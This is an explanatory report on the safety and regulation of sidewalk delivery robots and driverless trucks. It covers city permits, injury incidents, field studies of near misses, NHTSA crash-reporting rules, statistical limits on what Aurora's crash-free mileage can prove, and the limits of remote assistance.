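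How often robot deliveries replace car trips is uncertain. Serve told Glendale that its 20,000 deliveries there meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that every order would otherwise have come in its own car. Some would have come by bicycle or together with other orders, and some customers would have walked to the restaurant. WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026) reports that Coco's robots in Washington take deliveries that other drivers don't want. That makes the robots less of a threat to couriers' jobs, but it also makes each delivery less likely to replace a car trip.

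Glendale's staff surveyed 38 businesses about delivery robots. The 13 restaurants using the robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10 and said they delivered reliably, with little effect on staffing or the number of orders. If orders barely rose, most robot deliveries probably replaced other ways of getting the food, which supports part of Serve's claim. Several shops that didn't use the robots worried about pedestrian safety and crowded sidewalks, and the local chamber of commerce gave lukewarm support for robots in certain areas.

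Jobs divide people less predictably. Kassakhian worried about the livelihoods of delivery workers. His colleague Dan Brotman thought it would be good to replace a delivery driver with a robot because that would take a car off the road. They may both be right about the effects and disagree only about how much each one matters.

### Measured danger or shared space?

None of the four cities acted on a measured rate of injury. San Francisco debated a ban when nobody seemed to know whether a robot had hit anyone. Toronto's rule applied to every robot of the kind it described, regardless of its safety record. In Chicago, the petition's organiser had collected hundreds of incident reports, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). These reports show that people are having trouble with the robots, but nobody can calculate how often without a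 count of trips or encounters with pedestrians. People have been hurt, including a cyclist in Jersey City who suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center.

The restrictions had a rational basis even without proof of danger. The companies hold most of the data, so a city that waits for such proof depends on them to supply it. Cities also don't normally need proof of danger to control their sidewalks. A café usually needs a permit to put tables outside, even if nobody has ever tripped over a table, because it is using public space to make money. The same reasoning applies to a robot, perhaps more strongly, since it moves around and residents can't learn where to expect it.

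Much of the anger is about robots arriving before the public had a say. Kassakhian complained that they "just appeared on our streets and took over sidewalks". According to Hoodline, Chicago customers can opt out of robot delivery in their app, but pedestrians can't opt out of encountering the robots. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argued that cities should do their research and write rules before the robots arrive, so that companies don't outpace regulators as Uber and Lyft did. Glendale's experience supports this. Its council ended up with rules close to those its neighbours already had, but only after months of argument about a ban that never took effect.

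Consent is a limited test, though. Cities can't ask every pedestrian, so they have to rely on an alderman's survey or a council vote. Wheelchair users are a small minority in almost any ward, and a majority could approve robots that make it much harder for wheelchair users to get around. A vote is a reasonable way to decide whether a neighbourhood wants the robots at all, but a standard should ensure that wheelchair users can get past them however the vote goes.

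Japan and South Korea leave less to local opinion. Since April 2023, Japan has let small remotely operated robots use sidewalks under rules much like a pedestrian's, at no more than 6 km/h (under 4 mph). The operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least a week in advance, but doesn't need a council vote. South Korea opened its sidewalks that November to robots weighing up to 500 kilograms (about 1,100 pounds) if they pass a national safety certification and the operator has insurance. None of the American permits described here requires testing before public use in the same way. Japan also limits a robot's width to 70 centimetres. A robot that wide leaves a wheelchair user about 32 inches on a five-foot sidewalk, four inches less than the American minimum.

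## What does the safety record of delivery robots show?

Cities have licensed or banned delivery robots without knowing how often they hurt people. Nobody can work that out yet, because the public record consists of a few field studies, totals that companies chose to publish, and incidents that somebody filmed, sued over or reported to the police. We can still learn a fair amount from these sources about how the robots cause harm.

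### People hurt by robots

In September 2023 a parking attendant at Arizona State University waited for a delivery robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which runs large fleets on American campuses. According to an account of the police report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the attendant said that the robot reversed, knocked her down, tried to leave and then tried to back into her again. She had a four-inch cut on her arm, pain in her lower back and trouble walking. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reports that a Starship employee asked the police for her details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she has sued Starship for negligence and under strict product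 liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

In October 2025, a cyclist riding in an on-street bike lane in Jersey City broke his collarbone when he collided with an Avride robot making an Uber Eats delivery. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center says the robot appeared to leave immediately, until a bystander stopped it. A month earlier, a West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy collided with a delivery robot while riding his mobility scooter.

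The incident with the most injuries happened in Tallinn, Estonia, on October 26, 2026. A Starship robot entered a crosswalk against a red light at about 6 p.m., and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This was a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't stop a robot from misreading a similar signal elsewhere.

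The city's transport company said that the robot had left the scene, which may be an offence. Starship replied that the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive. The police had yet to establish what happened.

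In all three cases where we have an account of the aftermath, somebody complained that the robot left or tried to leave. A robot may not detect that it has hit someone, and if it only caused a bus to brake, there may be no impact to detect.

These cases also show that the speed and weight rules cities rely on have a limit, because a light, slow robot can't hit anyone very hard but can still make a faster road user fall or brake. Avride's Jersey City robots weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at no more than 5 mph, so most of the energy in the crash there probably came from the bicycle. In the Tallinn case, it came from the bus.

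Heavier robots are inherently more dangerous. Policy Options cites crash tests showing that 60-kilogram robots travelling at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children, whose heads and torsos they strike directly. A robot at Pennsylvania's legal limits for weight and speed would have about 13 times the kinetic energy of the robots in those tests.

### Broken glass and blocked paths

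A Serve delivery robot smashed a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, and two days later a Coco robot broke another. The Serve robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered into the glass, according to Popular Science. Serve said nobody was hurt. It later disclosed that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, and it changed how its robots operate near bus shelters, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*.

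Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compared such crashes to the "edge cases" of self-driving cars, which are situations that developers haven't yet modelled. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports his view that millions of things can go wrong on a sidewalk. That is probably true, but bus shelters are among the most ordinary things there. Two companies' robots hit glass in the same week, which looks more like a gap in testing than bad luck.

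Delivery robots probably cause obstructions much more often than collisions, but obstructions leave less evidence. In 2022, Tel Aviv residents, including mothers with strollers, complained that robots stopped at obstacles and completely blocked narrow sidewalks. The organiser of Chicago's petition says people there often step into the street to get out of the robots' way, and that robots have blocked emergency vehicles by behaving erratically at crosswalks. In September 2022, a Serve robot drove through a police cordon at Hollywood High School after a bystander lifted the tape.

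Press reports are a poor basis for counting delivery robot collisions. According to MyJoyOnline, Glendale's Ardy Kassakhian described seeing a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, but Ynetnews' *Stuck on the sidewalk* described it as a collision. A count based on news stories would therefore include a collision that apparently never happened.

Delivery robots also get hit. A driver in Kentucky ran over a Starship robot, which was less than two feet tall and easy to miss from the driver's seat of an SUV (Lawler, *The time a human-driven car ran over an autonomous robot*). In January 2026, a passenger train in Miami struck a Coco robot on the tracks. Having nobody inside to be hurt is a real advantage, but a driver who swerves or anyone who steps onto the tracks to rescue the robot is still in danger.

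### What researchers saw

Researchers can avoid some of the bias in news reports by watching robots whether or not anything goes wrong. The most careful attempt was at Northern Arizona University, where Starship ran about 30 robots. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues put cameras at ten busy places on campus for five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes.

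Collisions are too rare to study in a week, so the researchers measured near misses. They marked the patch of ground where the paths of a robot and a person crossed, then timed the gap between the first leaving it and the second arriving. A gap of up to 1.5 seconds counted as a dangerous conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as a moderate conflict, and 3 to 5 seconds as a normal interaction. They left out people who deliberately stepped in front of a robot.

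The video showed 201 interactions. Of the 192 that involved pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous conflicts, 38 of them involving pedestrians, and 66 were moderate conflicts. The counts at each site suggest that robots made very roughly 3,000 passes during the video, or about one dangerous conflict per 75 passes.

The word "dangerous" probably overstates the risk. At 4 mph a robot covers about nine feet in 1.5 seconds, and people on a crowded path often pass each other with smaller gaps. The researchers called their thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary" and took them partly from a study of cyclists and turning cars. They also didn't measure how often two pedestrians came equally close, so we can't tell whether robots made the paths more dangerous than extra people would have.

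The gap was zero in 12 of the conflicts, meaning either that the robot and the pedestrian had collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. The study doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell from its 187 hours of video how many collisions there were.

The researchers recorded whether the robot or the person reached the crossing point first, and it was the robot in 57 percent of interactions. *Policy Options* wrote that the robots were mostly to blame for the conflicts, but a robot that arrived first may have cut the person off or may simply have been ahead. Still, the odds of a more serious conflict were nearly six times as high when the robot arrived first. The odds were about half as high when the robot and the person were heading towards each other, probably because people could see the robot coming.

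The number of interactions between robots and pedestrians depended heavily on location. The researchers recorded 55 at a site where three paths joined, 14 of them dangerous, and none at a site that was nearly as wide and much busier but had no paths joining it. A company could probably reduce conflicts considerably just by choosing different routes.

A study in Pittsburgh seems to suggest otherwise. Carnegie Mellon University researchers watched small Kiwibot robots for 25 hours during a 2021 city pilot and saw no collisions or near collisions, according to *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023). But no more than three robots were out at once, they mostly used wide or quiet sidewalks, they never went out in heavy rain or snow, and they stopped when people came close.

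The pilot's own log is more informative. Robots made about 1,400 trips, nearly all of them simulated deliveries with no cargo, and residents and company staff documented 17 incidents involving other people. Most were attacks on the robots. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it in a dumpster. One robot collided with a vehicle and another with a customer sitting at a café, but the observers saw neither collision.

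This is one of the few public records that include both incidents and trips, which are needed to calculate a rate. But the pilot was too small to show whether the robots were safe. One person was hit in 1,400 trips, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 250 trips to one in 56,000.

Some of the hazards the observers noticed would never appear in a log. In one case, a robot had broken no ordinary rule, but a woman stepped into the street because the two dogs she was walking were barking at it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

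Neither study has much evidence about disabled people. The Pittsburgh team rarely saw anyone using mobility equipment. They interviewed one woman in a wheelchair, who rated the robot five out of five for safety because it stopped and waited until she had moved. Two years earlier, in the same city, a robot had blocked the curb ramp that Emily Ackerman needed by stopping on it.

Interviews fill part of this gap. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes earlier research in which people with motor disabilities reported robots blocking curb ramps, and people with visual impairments called service robots "dangerous" and "unfamiliar". Interviews can't show how common these problems are, but cameras may miss them entirely, because a blind person who takes another street to avoid the robots won't appear in the video.

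### Incidents per what?

After one of Coco's robots broke the bus shelter, the company said this was the first time one had hit "a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot smashes into Old Town bus shelter* (2026). Even if that is accurate, one crash in a million miles is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high. A bigger problem is that the statement covers only structures and omits how many people the robots hit, how many ramps they blocked and how much of the distance a remote employee drove.

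Starship has made even more deliveries. Gehrke and colleagues report 3 million by February 2022, and the company announced more than 9 million in 2025. The tiny rate we would get by dividing the known injuries by that number would be meaningless because nobody outside the company knows how many injuries there were. We also can't tell from the number of deliveries how far the robots went or how many people they passed.

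A rate would still depend on what we divided by. Suppose two fleets each make 100,000 deliveries in a year, but Fleet A makes short trips around a campus and Fleet B makes longer ones through a city.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Miles travelled | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours on the sidewalk, including waiting | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| People injured | 5 | 10 |
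| Injuries per 100,000 deliveries | 5 | 10 |
| Injuries per 100,000 miles | 10 | 5 |
| Injuries per 100,000 hours | 10 | 10 |

Fleet B is twice as dangerous per delivery, half as dangerous per mile and equally dangerous per hour. All three rates are correct. The rate per delivery is useful for comparing robots with human couriers, since both do the same job. The hourly rate is better for measuring obstruction, because a robot waiting on the sidewalk takes up space without adding miles.

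None of these figures measures the risk to a pedestrian, because that requires a count of the people the robots pass. Fleet B may meet ten times as many people as Fleet A, in which case each encounter with its robots would be much safer. A company that publishes only one of these figures can choose the most flattering one.

### Who has to be told?

No US authority appears to have a general right to be notified when a sidewalk robot injures someone. NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting applies to motor vehicles. Federal law defines these as vehicles made primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways, and a robot made for the sidewalk doesn't seem to fit that definition. Robots that Virginia allows onto roads at up to 25 mph are harder to classify.

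In December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided at an intersection in Los Angeles. Waymo has to report a crash like that to NHTSA if it causes enough damage. Serve doesn't, and it also doesn't have to tell the agency if its robot hits a pedestrian on the sidewalk.

Other federal agencies don't fill the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires reports about dangerous consumer products, but delivery companies generally run the robots themselves rather than selling them to consumers. Employers must tell workplace safety regulators when an accident at work puts an employee in hospital overnight for treatment. That could cover someone like the Arizona attendant, but her employer, not Starship, would have to report it. The rule doesn't require a report when a passing pedestrian is hurt.

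State laws mostly don't fill the gap in injury reporting either. The Virginia, Florida and Texas statutes on delivery robots contain no special duty to report injuries. Under Florida law, a delivery robot also isn't a vehicle unless another law expressly makes it one, so the ordinary rules on reporting traffic crashes may not apply. The police can still write a report if someone calls them, as they did in Arizona.

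That leaves cities to collect the data. Chicago, for example, gets monthly reports from companies. Pittsburgh's pilot combined company reports with residents' calls to 911 and the city's 311 line, which is better than relying on either alone because a company may not know that its robot scraped someone's ankle, and residents may not report a near miss. But these arrangements vary by city, and the New Jersey centre lists inconsistent incident reporting among the main gaps in how cities govern the robots.

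NHTSA's reporting terms for Nuro's R2X were far stricter, and a city could put similar terms in a sidewalk permit at little cost. The city would need to define incidents to include blocked ramps and falls without contact, since a rule that counted only people struck by robots would have missed all nine passengers on the Tallinn bus. It would also need the robots' operating hours and miles, and ideally a sample of pedestrian counts.

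### Delivery vehicles on the road

Larger delivery vehicles that use the road are motor vehicles, so in the United States the Standing General Order can cover them, but there is still little American safety data on them. Nuro has advertised more than a million miles of automated driving without a crash that was its fault, but the company judged fault itself, and the total doesn't separate its occupantless vehicles from test cars with a person aboard. Nuro stopped running its own delivery vehicles before they had driven enough to show how often they would cause serious injuries.

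China has far more of them. Several companies there make vans that carry parcels between depots and neighbourhoods with no one on board, and one company, Neolix, said in 2025 that it had put more than 10,000 into service. Videos of their mishaps circulate online, but there seems to be no official or scholarly crash count from which to calculate a rate.

China's fleets are large enough to provide safety data that American fleets can't. If 10,000 vans each drove 50 miles a day, they would cover 100 million miles in about 200 days. That is enough to start comparing even fatal crashes with those of human drivers, if someone published both the crashes and the miles.

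## What does the crash record of driverless trucks show?

American companies must tell NHTSA about serious crashes involving their driverless trucks, but they don't have to report how far the trucks have driven, so the mileage figures are ones the companies volunteer. Aurora's trucks had covered about 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, and the company attributes no collisions to its system. That record is good but short, since human truck drivers with an average crash rate would have roughly even odds of driving that far without a police-reported crash.

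### What companies must report

The Standing General Order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Some develop automated driving systems, and others make Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. The order covers only crashes on publicly accessible roads. Its 30-second window means a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that a safety driver took over just before the impact.

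For vehicles with an ADS, the deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- The company has five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user".
- It has until the 15th of the following month for other crashes with property damage. It must report these if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something.

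The time limit starts when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts.

The order defines a crash broadly. If a truck swerves and two cars hit each other as they avoid it, the truck's company must report the crash even though nothing touched the truck. But a crash must involve some impact. If a driverless truck made a bus brake so hard that its passengers fell, as a delivery robot did in Tallinn, the company probably wouldn't have to report it.

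NHTSA relaxed the order in a revision that took effect in June 2025, dropping a one-day deadline for some reports. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, update old reports when they have no new information, or repeat what another company has already reported. They also no longer have to report most minor collisions in which someone else hit the automated vehicle. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, compared with 31,319 under the previous approval.

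The agency probably lost little useful information from most of this, since a scratch from a car that backed into a parked robotaxi rarely reveals a defect. But crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable, so a fall in the total may only reflect the new reporting threshold.

The larger gap is that the order has never required companies to report mileage. In April, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to collect each fleet's monthly miles by location. The agency declined. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects that was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies.

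Individual crash reports are a reasonable way to look for defects, because a truck that steers into a barrier for no reason has a fault however many miles the fleet has driven. But without mileage figures, nobody outside the companies can work out how often driverless trucks crash. OOIDA, the association of small trucking businesses, complained in comments quoted by Land Line that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves truckers and the public uninformed. The complaint is fair about mileage but goes too far about crashes, since crash reports are compulsory for the named companies.

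### Heavy trucks in the federal reports

Very few of the reported crashes involve trucks. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a review of the reports for NHTSA, found 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an ADS had been on within 30 seconds before the crash. Heavy vehicles account for 37 of them, about 2.5 percent. Nearly all the rest involved cars and other light vehicles.

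Wiacek reports who struck whom, and whether a safety driver was aboard, only for the light vehicles. Most of the 37 heavy vehicles probably had someone at the wheel, because the study period ends about two months after Aurora launched its driverless service. We also can't calculate a crash rate for the heavy vehicles without their mileage.

NHTSA publishes the individual reports, with the company's name, the vehicle's make and model and usually a description of the crash, so a reader could sort the newer truck crashes by hand, though slowly. IIHS found many duplicate records, some with conflicting information, and complained that companies had blacked out entire descriptions. With trucks in particular, it also isn't obvious what a company should enter in the field for the type of driver or operator when an observer sits behind the wheel but isn't supposed to drive.

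The crash record for light vehicles, many of them robotaxis, shows more clearly who hits whom. Another vehicle ran into the automated one in 97 percent of rear-end crashes and in 94 percent of sideswipes and similar crashes between vehicles going the same way. In about 60 percent of all crashes with the ADS engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped.

This pattern may not hold for trucks. Robotaxis spend much of their time waiting at lights or picking up passengers on city streets, where other drivers bump into them. A truck on an interstate is usually moving at highway speed, so it has fewer chances to be hit while stopped and more chances to hit someone else.

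### The miles that companies report

Aurora has published the most useful figures. It reports that its trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles on public roads in October 2025 (*Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025) and 250,000 in January 2026 (*Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives more than 370,000 by April, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" (the Aurora Driver is the company's ADS). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles as of June. In late July, Aurora (2026) repeated the claim of zero attributed collisions but gave the distance only as "hundreds of thousands" of driverless miles.

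For nearly all of those miles, the observer that Paccar asked for sat in the driver's seat, because Aurora didn't introduce trucks without one until mid-2026. The miles are still good evidence about the software's driving if the observers never touched the controls, but they are much weaker evidence about how a truck with nobody inside handles a breakdown or a police stop.

Aurora also reports more than 5.3 million commercial miles up to the end of April 2026, but most were driven with a safety driver on board. Those miles helped the company find faults in its software. They can't show how the trucks would have performed alone, because the record leaves out crashes that a safety driver prevented.

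Other developers have published fewer comparable figures. Kodiak's driverless trucks have worked mainly on private roads in the oil fields, and the company has reported their paid hours. The federal order covers only publicly accessible roads, so a crash on a private oil-field road need not appear in NHTSA's data. Gatik, which runs smaller box trucks between warehouses and shops, has reported the number of orders completed. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, whose trucks use Aurora's system, plans to start driverless operations in early 2027.

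### "Involved in" and "attributed to"

A vehicle is involved in a crash if it hits something, if something hits it, or if its driving allegedly contributes to a crash between others. Attributing a crash to a vehicle requires a judgement about the cause, and in Aurora's statement the company makes that judgement itself. So "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" doesn't mean that nobody has collided with an Aurora truck.

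A robotaxi crash in Atlanta in October 2026 shows why companies want the distinction. According to the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo car had stopped to let through a pickup truck that was driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The pickup turned, and its trailer scraped the stationary car. By Waymo's account, its car was clearly not at fault, but the company had to report the crash because its passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries.

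Other cases are less clear. Suppose a driverless truck brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van rear-ends it. The police may blame the van's driver for following too closely, and the truck company may leave the crash out of its attributed total. But a human driver would probably have driven over the bag. A count of all crashes involving the truck would include this one, but also many that no driver could have prevented. It would be best for the company to publish both counts, with descriptions of the crashes, so that others can check how it assigned the blame.

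The TuSimple crash of 2022 shows how much can depend on that judgement. In December 2021, TuSimple, a San Diego company, ran a truck about 80 miles between Tucson and Phoenix with nobody aboard. The following April, another of its trucks, carrying a safety driver and an engineer, suddenly veered left on Interstate 10 near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

According to an internal TuSimple document described by the Wall Street Journal that August, the people in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it. The truck then carried out a left-turn command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error and said it had changed the system so the mistake couldn't happen again. Outside engineers consulted by the newspaper thought the real fault was in the steering software, which should discard a command within a fraction of a second and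 shouldn't allow so sharp a turn at highway speed, whatever the people in the cab have done.

The engineers seem to have the stronger argument. People will sometimes restart a computer incorrectly, and a system that steers a heavy truck has to be safe when they do. But a company that accepted TuSimple's explanation could have recorded the crash as human error and reported no collisions attributed to its system.

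Disclosure was also slow. TuSimple filed a report, and federal regulators made the crash public in June, about two months after it happened. The federal order did alert regulators to the crash, but people sharing the highway with TuSimple's trucks didn't learn about the old command behind it until August, when the press reported on a leaked document.

If the cab had been empty, neither the people who made the mistake nor the person who could grab the wheel would have been there. The fault in the software would have remained. Someone at a terminal or a remote desk still has to start the system, and can also make a mistake doing so.

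### How much can a clean record prove?

If trucks drive n miles without a crash, we can be 95 percent confident that their true crash rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. This statistical rule assumes that crashes happen independently at a constant average rate. If that rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.

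For 440,000 miles, the limit is 3 divided by 0.44 million, or about 6.8 collisions per million miles. The record rules out higher rates but is compatible with any lower rate.

Human drivers crash considerably less often than 6.8 times per million miles. Federal figures for the early 2020s show that roughly 500,000 large trucks a year were in police-reported crashes, and between 5,000 and 6,000 were in fatal ones, over about 330 billion miles. That is around 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At 1.5 crashes per million miles, we would expect 0.66 crashes in 440,000 miles, and the chance of having none is about 52 percent.

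| Miles without an event | Highest rate still plausible, per million miles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | Aurora, October 2025 |
| 250,000 | 12 | Aurora, January 2026 |
| 370,000 | 8.1 | Aurora, April 2026 |
| 440,000 | 6.8 | Aurora, June 2026 |
| 2 million | 1.5 | Human rate for police-reported crashes |
| About 180 million | 0.017 | Human rate for fatal crashes |

Aurora would therefore need about 2 million miles without a crash to show that its trucks crash no more often than trucks with human drivers. A single crash would raise that to about 3.2 million. The trucks' true crash rate could just as well be far below the human one, so needing this many miles isn't evidence that they are dangerous.

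Even the 2 million figure understates the miles Aurora would need, for two reasons. Aurora counts only collisions that it attributes to its system, whereas the rate for human drivers includes crashes in which someone else hit the truck. If human truck drivers caused half of their crashes, the fair benchmark would be 0.75 crashes per million miles, and Aurora would need 4 million miles. The human rate also covers city streets and winter storms, while Aurora has driven mostly on southern interstates, which are safer per mile than most other roads. A comparison limited to similar roads and weather would require still more miles.

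The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. In May Aurora was preparing a software release for heavier rain and more complicated construction zones, along with new sensors and a new model of truck. Each change may make the trucks safer, but miles driven by the old system in lighter rain are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform in heavier rain, so the company can't simply add the miles from both together.

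Aurora may soon have enough miles for the simpler comparisons. In the spring, the driverless trucks it runs for one customer, Werner, were each averaging more than 4,000 miles a week, or by Aurora's estimate at least 225,000 a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover 45 million miles a year. They would reach 4 million miles in about a month and the 180 million needed to compare fatal crashes in about four years. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would reach 180 million in less than ten months.

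Injury crashes and hard braking are more common than fatal crashes, so tracking them could reveal a problem with driverless trucks sooner than waiting for fatal crashes would. Hard braking is only useful for this if it predicts crashes reasonably well.

The same rule applies to the warning beacons in FMCSA's waiver. Ten hours of flashing without a collision rules out only rates above about 0.3 crashes an hour, or one every three hours and twenty minutes, and nobody thought the rate was that high.

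### What robotaxis can tell us about trucks

Robotaxis have driven enough miles to allow a proper comparison with human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that driverless cars from Waymo, the best-known robotaxi company, had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

The main difficulty was that companies report far smaller incidents to NHTSA than people report to the police. According to IIHS, the researchers first discarded a quarter of the separate records because the vehicle wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, or might have, in only 22 percent of them. For human drivers, they used state databases of police-reported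 crashes. The mileage came from the Federal Highway Administration and Waymo.

Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report leaves some room for error, but that error probably doesn't explain the result. People often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would, which makes the human record look better than it is. If anything, this would lead the study to underestimate Waymo's advantage.

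In 97 percent of the rear-end crashes in NHTSA's data, another vehicle hit the automated one. At least for Waymo, this share seems to arise largely because its cars so rarely hit anyone from behind, rather than because they brake in ways other drivers don't expect. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human-driven vehicles did, and that other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often.

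The study is good evidence that software can drive more safely than people, since Waymo's software already does so on city streets. But its figures don't apply to Aurora's or Kodiak's trucks, which run different software, need much more distance to stop and meet different hazards, such as debris in the lane when traveling at 65 mph. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied, and Waymo stopped developing its own trucks in 2023.

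The consequences of a crash differ too. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph has about 75 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound robotaxi at 30 mph. Driverless trucks could crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's cars do, and still kill more people if their crashes were worse. We would therefore need to compare deaths and serious injuries as well as the number of crashes.

This kind of study may not remain possible even for robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues read individual crash descriptions, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow, and they relied on a company that was willing to share its mileage. Truck developers could make a similar study much easier by publishing their miles every month, by state and type of road, and by counting miles with nobody in the cab separately from miles with an observer.

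## Can a person watching from far away replace the person on board?

All the main companies running driverless vehicles in the United States employ remote staff to assist the vehicles. They can respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance and talk to the police, and at Tesla they can also steer a stuck car at low speed. They can't brake in time for a child who runs into the road, and the companies don't expect them to.

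Much of what the public knows about this work comes from Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies 14 questions in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that none of the companies would disclose how often its staff intervene.

### Watching, advising and driving

The closest substitute for a safety driver would be someone who follows one vehicle on a screen for its whole trip. This would save little labour, and people are bad at it. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that volunteers watching a pointer for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says its staff don't monitor cars continuously. They wait in a pool, answer a question from one car, usually within seconds, and return to the pool.

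In remote assistance, a delivery robot at a crossing with no signal might request a remote worker's approval to cross. The worker looks left and right through the robot's cameras and approves. If three seconds pass between the look to the left and the approval, a car coming from the left at 30 mph has moved 132 feet, so the robot has to check the traffic again itself. A parked van may also hide a cyclist from the cameras, where a person at the curb could lean out to look. If the connection drops halfway across, the robot shouldn't simply stop, because it would be in the road.

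A truck on an interstate has less time to wait for an answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might request help. Suppose cones block its lane and it requests guidance on whether it may pass them on the left. A specialist can confirm what the cones mean, but the software decides whether there is a safe way past. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, but those drivers can also get out and look at what is in the road.

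In remote driving, the distant person works the controls. Tesla told Markey that it allows this only as a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In May 2026, one of its robotaxis stopped on a dead-end road in Houston and needed help getting out. The car went onto a grassy slope, and the operator drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Someone standing beside the car might well have seen the stump.

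### Half a second of delay

Video takes time to reach the remote worker, and a command takes time to travel back. If each takes a quarter of a second, the vehicle travels for half a second before even an instant response could reach it. In that time it covers about 3.7 feet (1.1 metres) at 5 mph and about 48 feet (14.5 metres) at 65 mph.

A remote driver also takes time to react. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 11 feet of travel at 5 mph and 143 feet at 65 mph. Remote driving can therefore work for a sidewalk robot or a car moving slowly out of a dead end, but it would be a poor way to control a truck on an interstate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

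The companies gave Markey's office these details, with delays measured in one direction:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 milliseconds |
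| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, though a tool used only in training can prompt a stopped car to leave its lane at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

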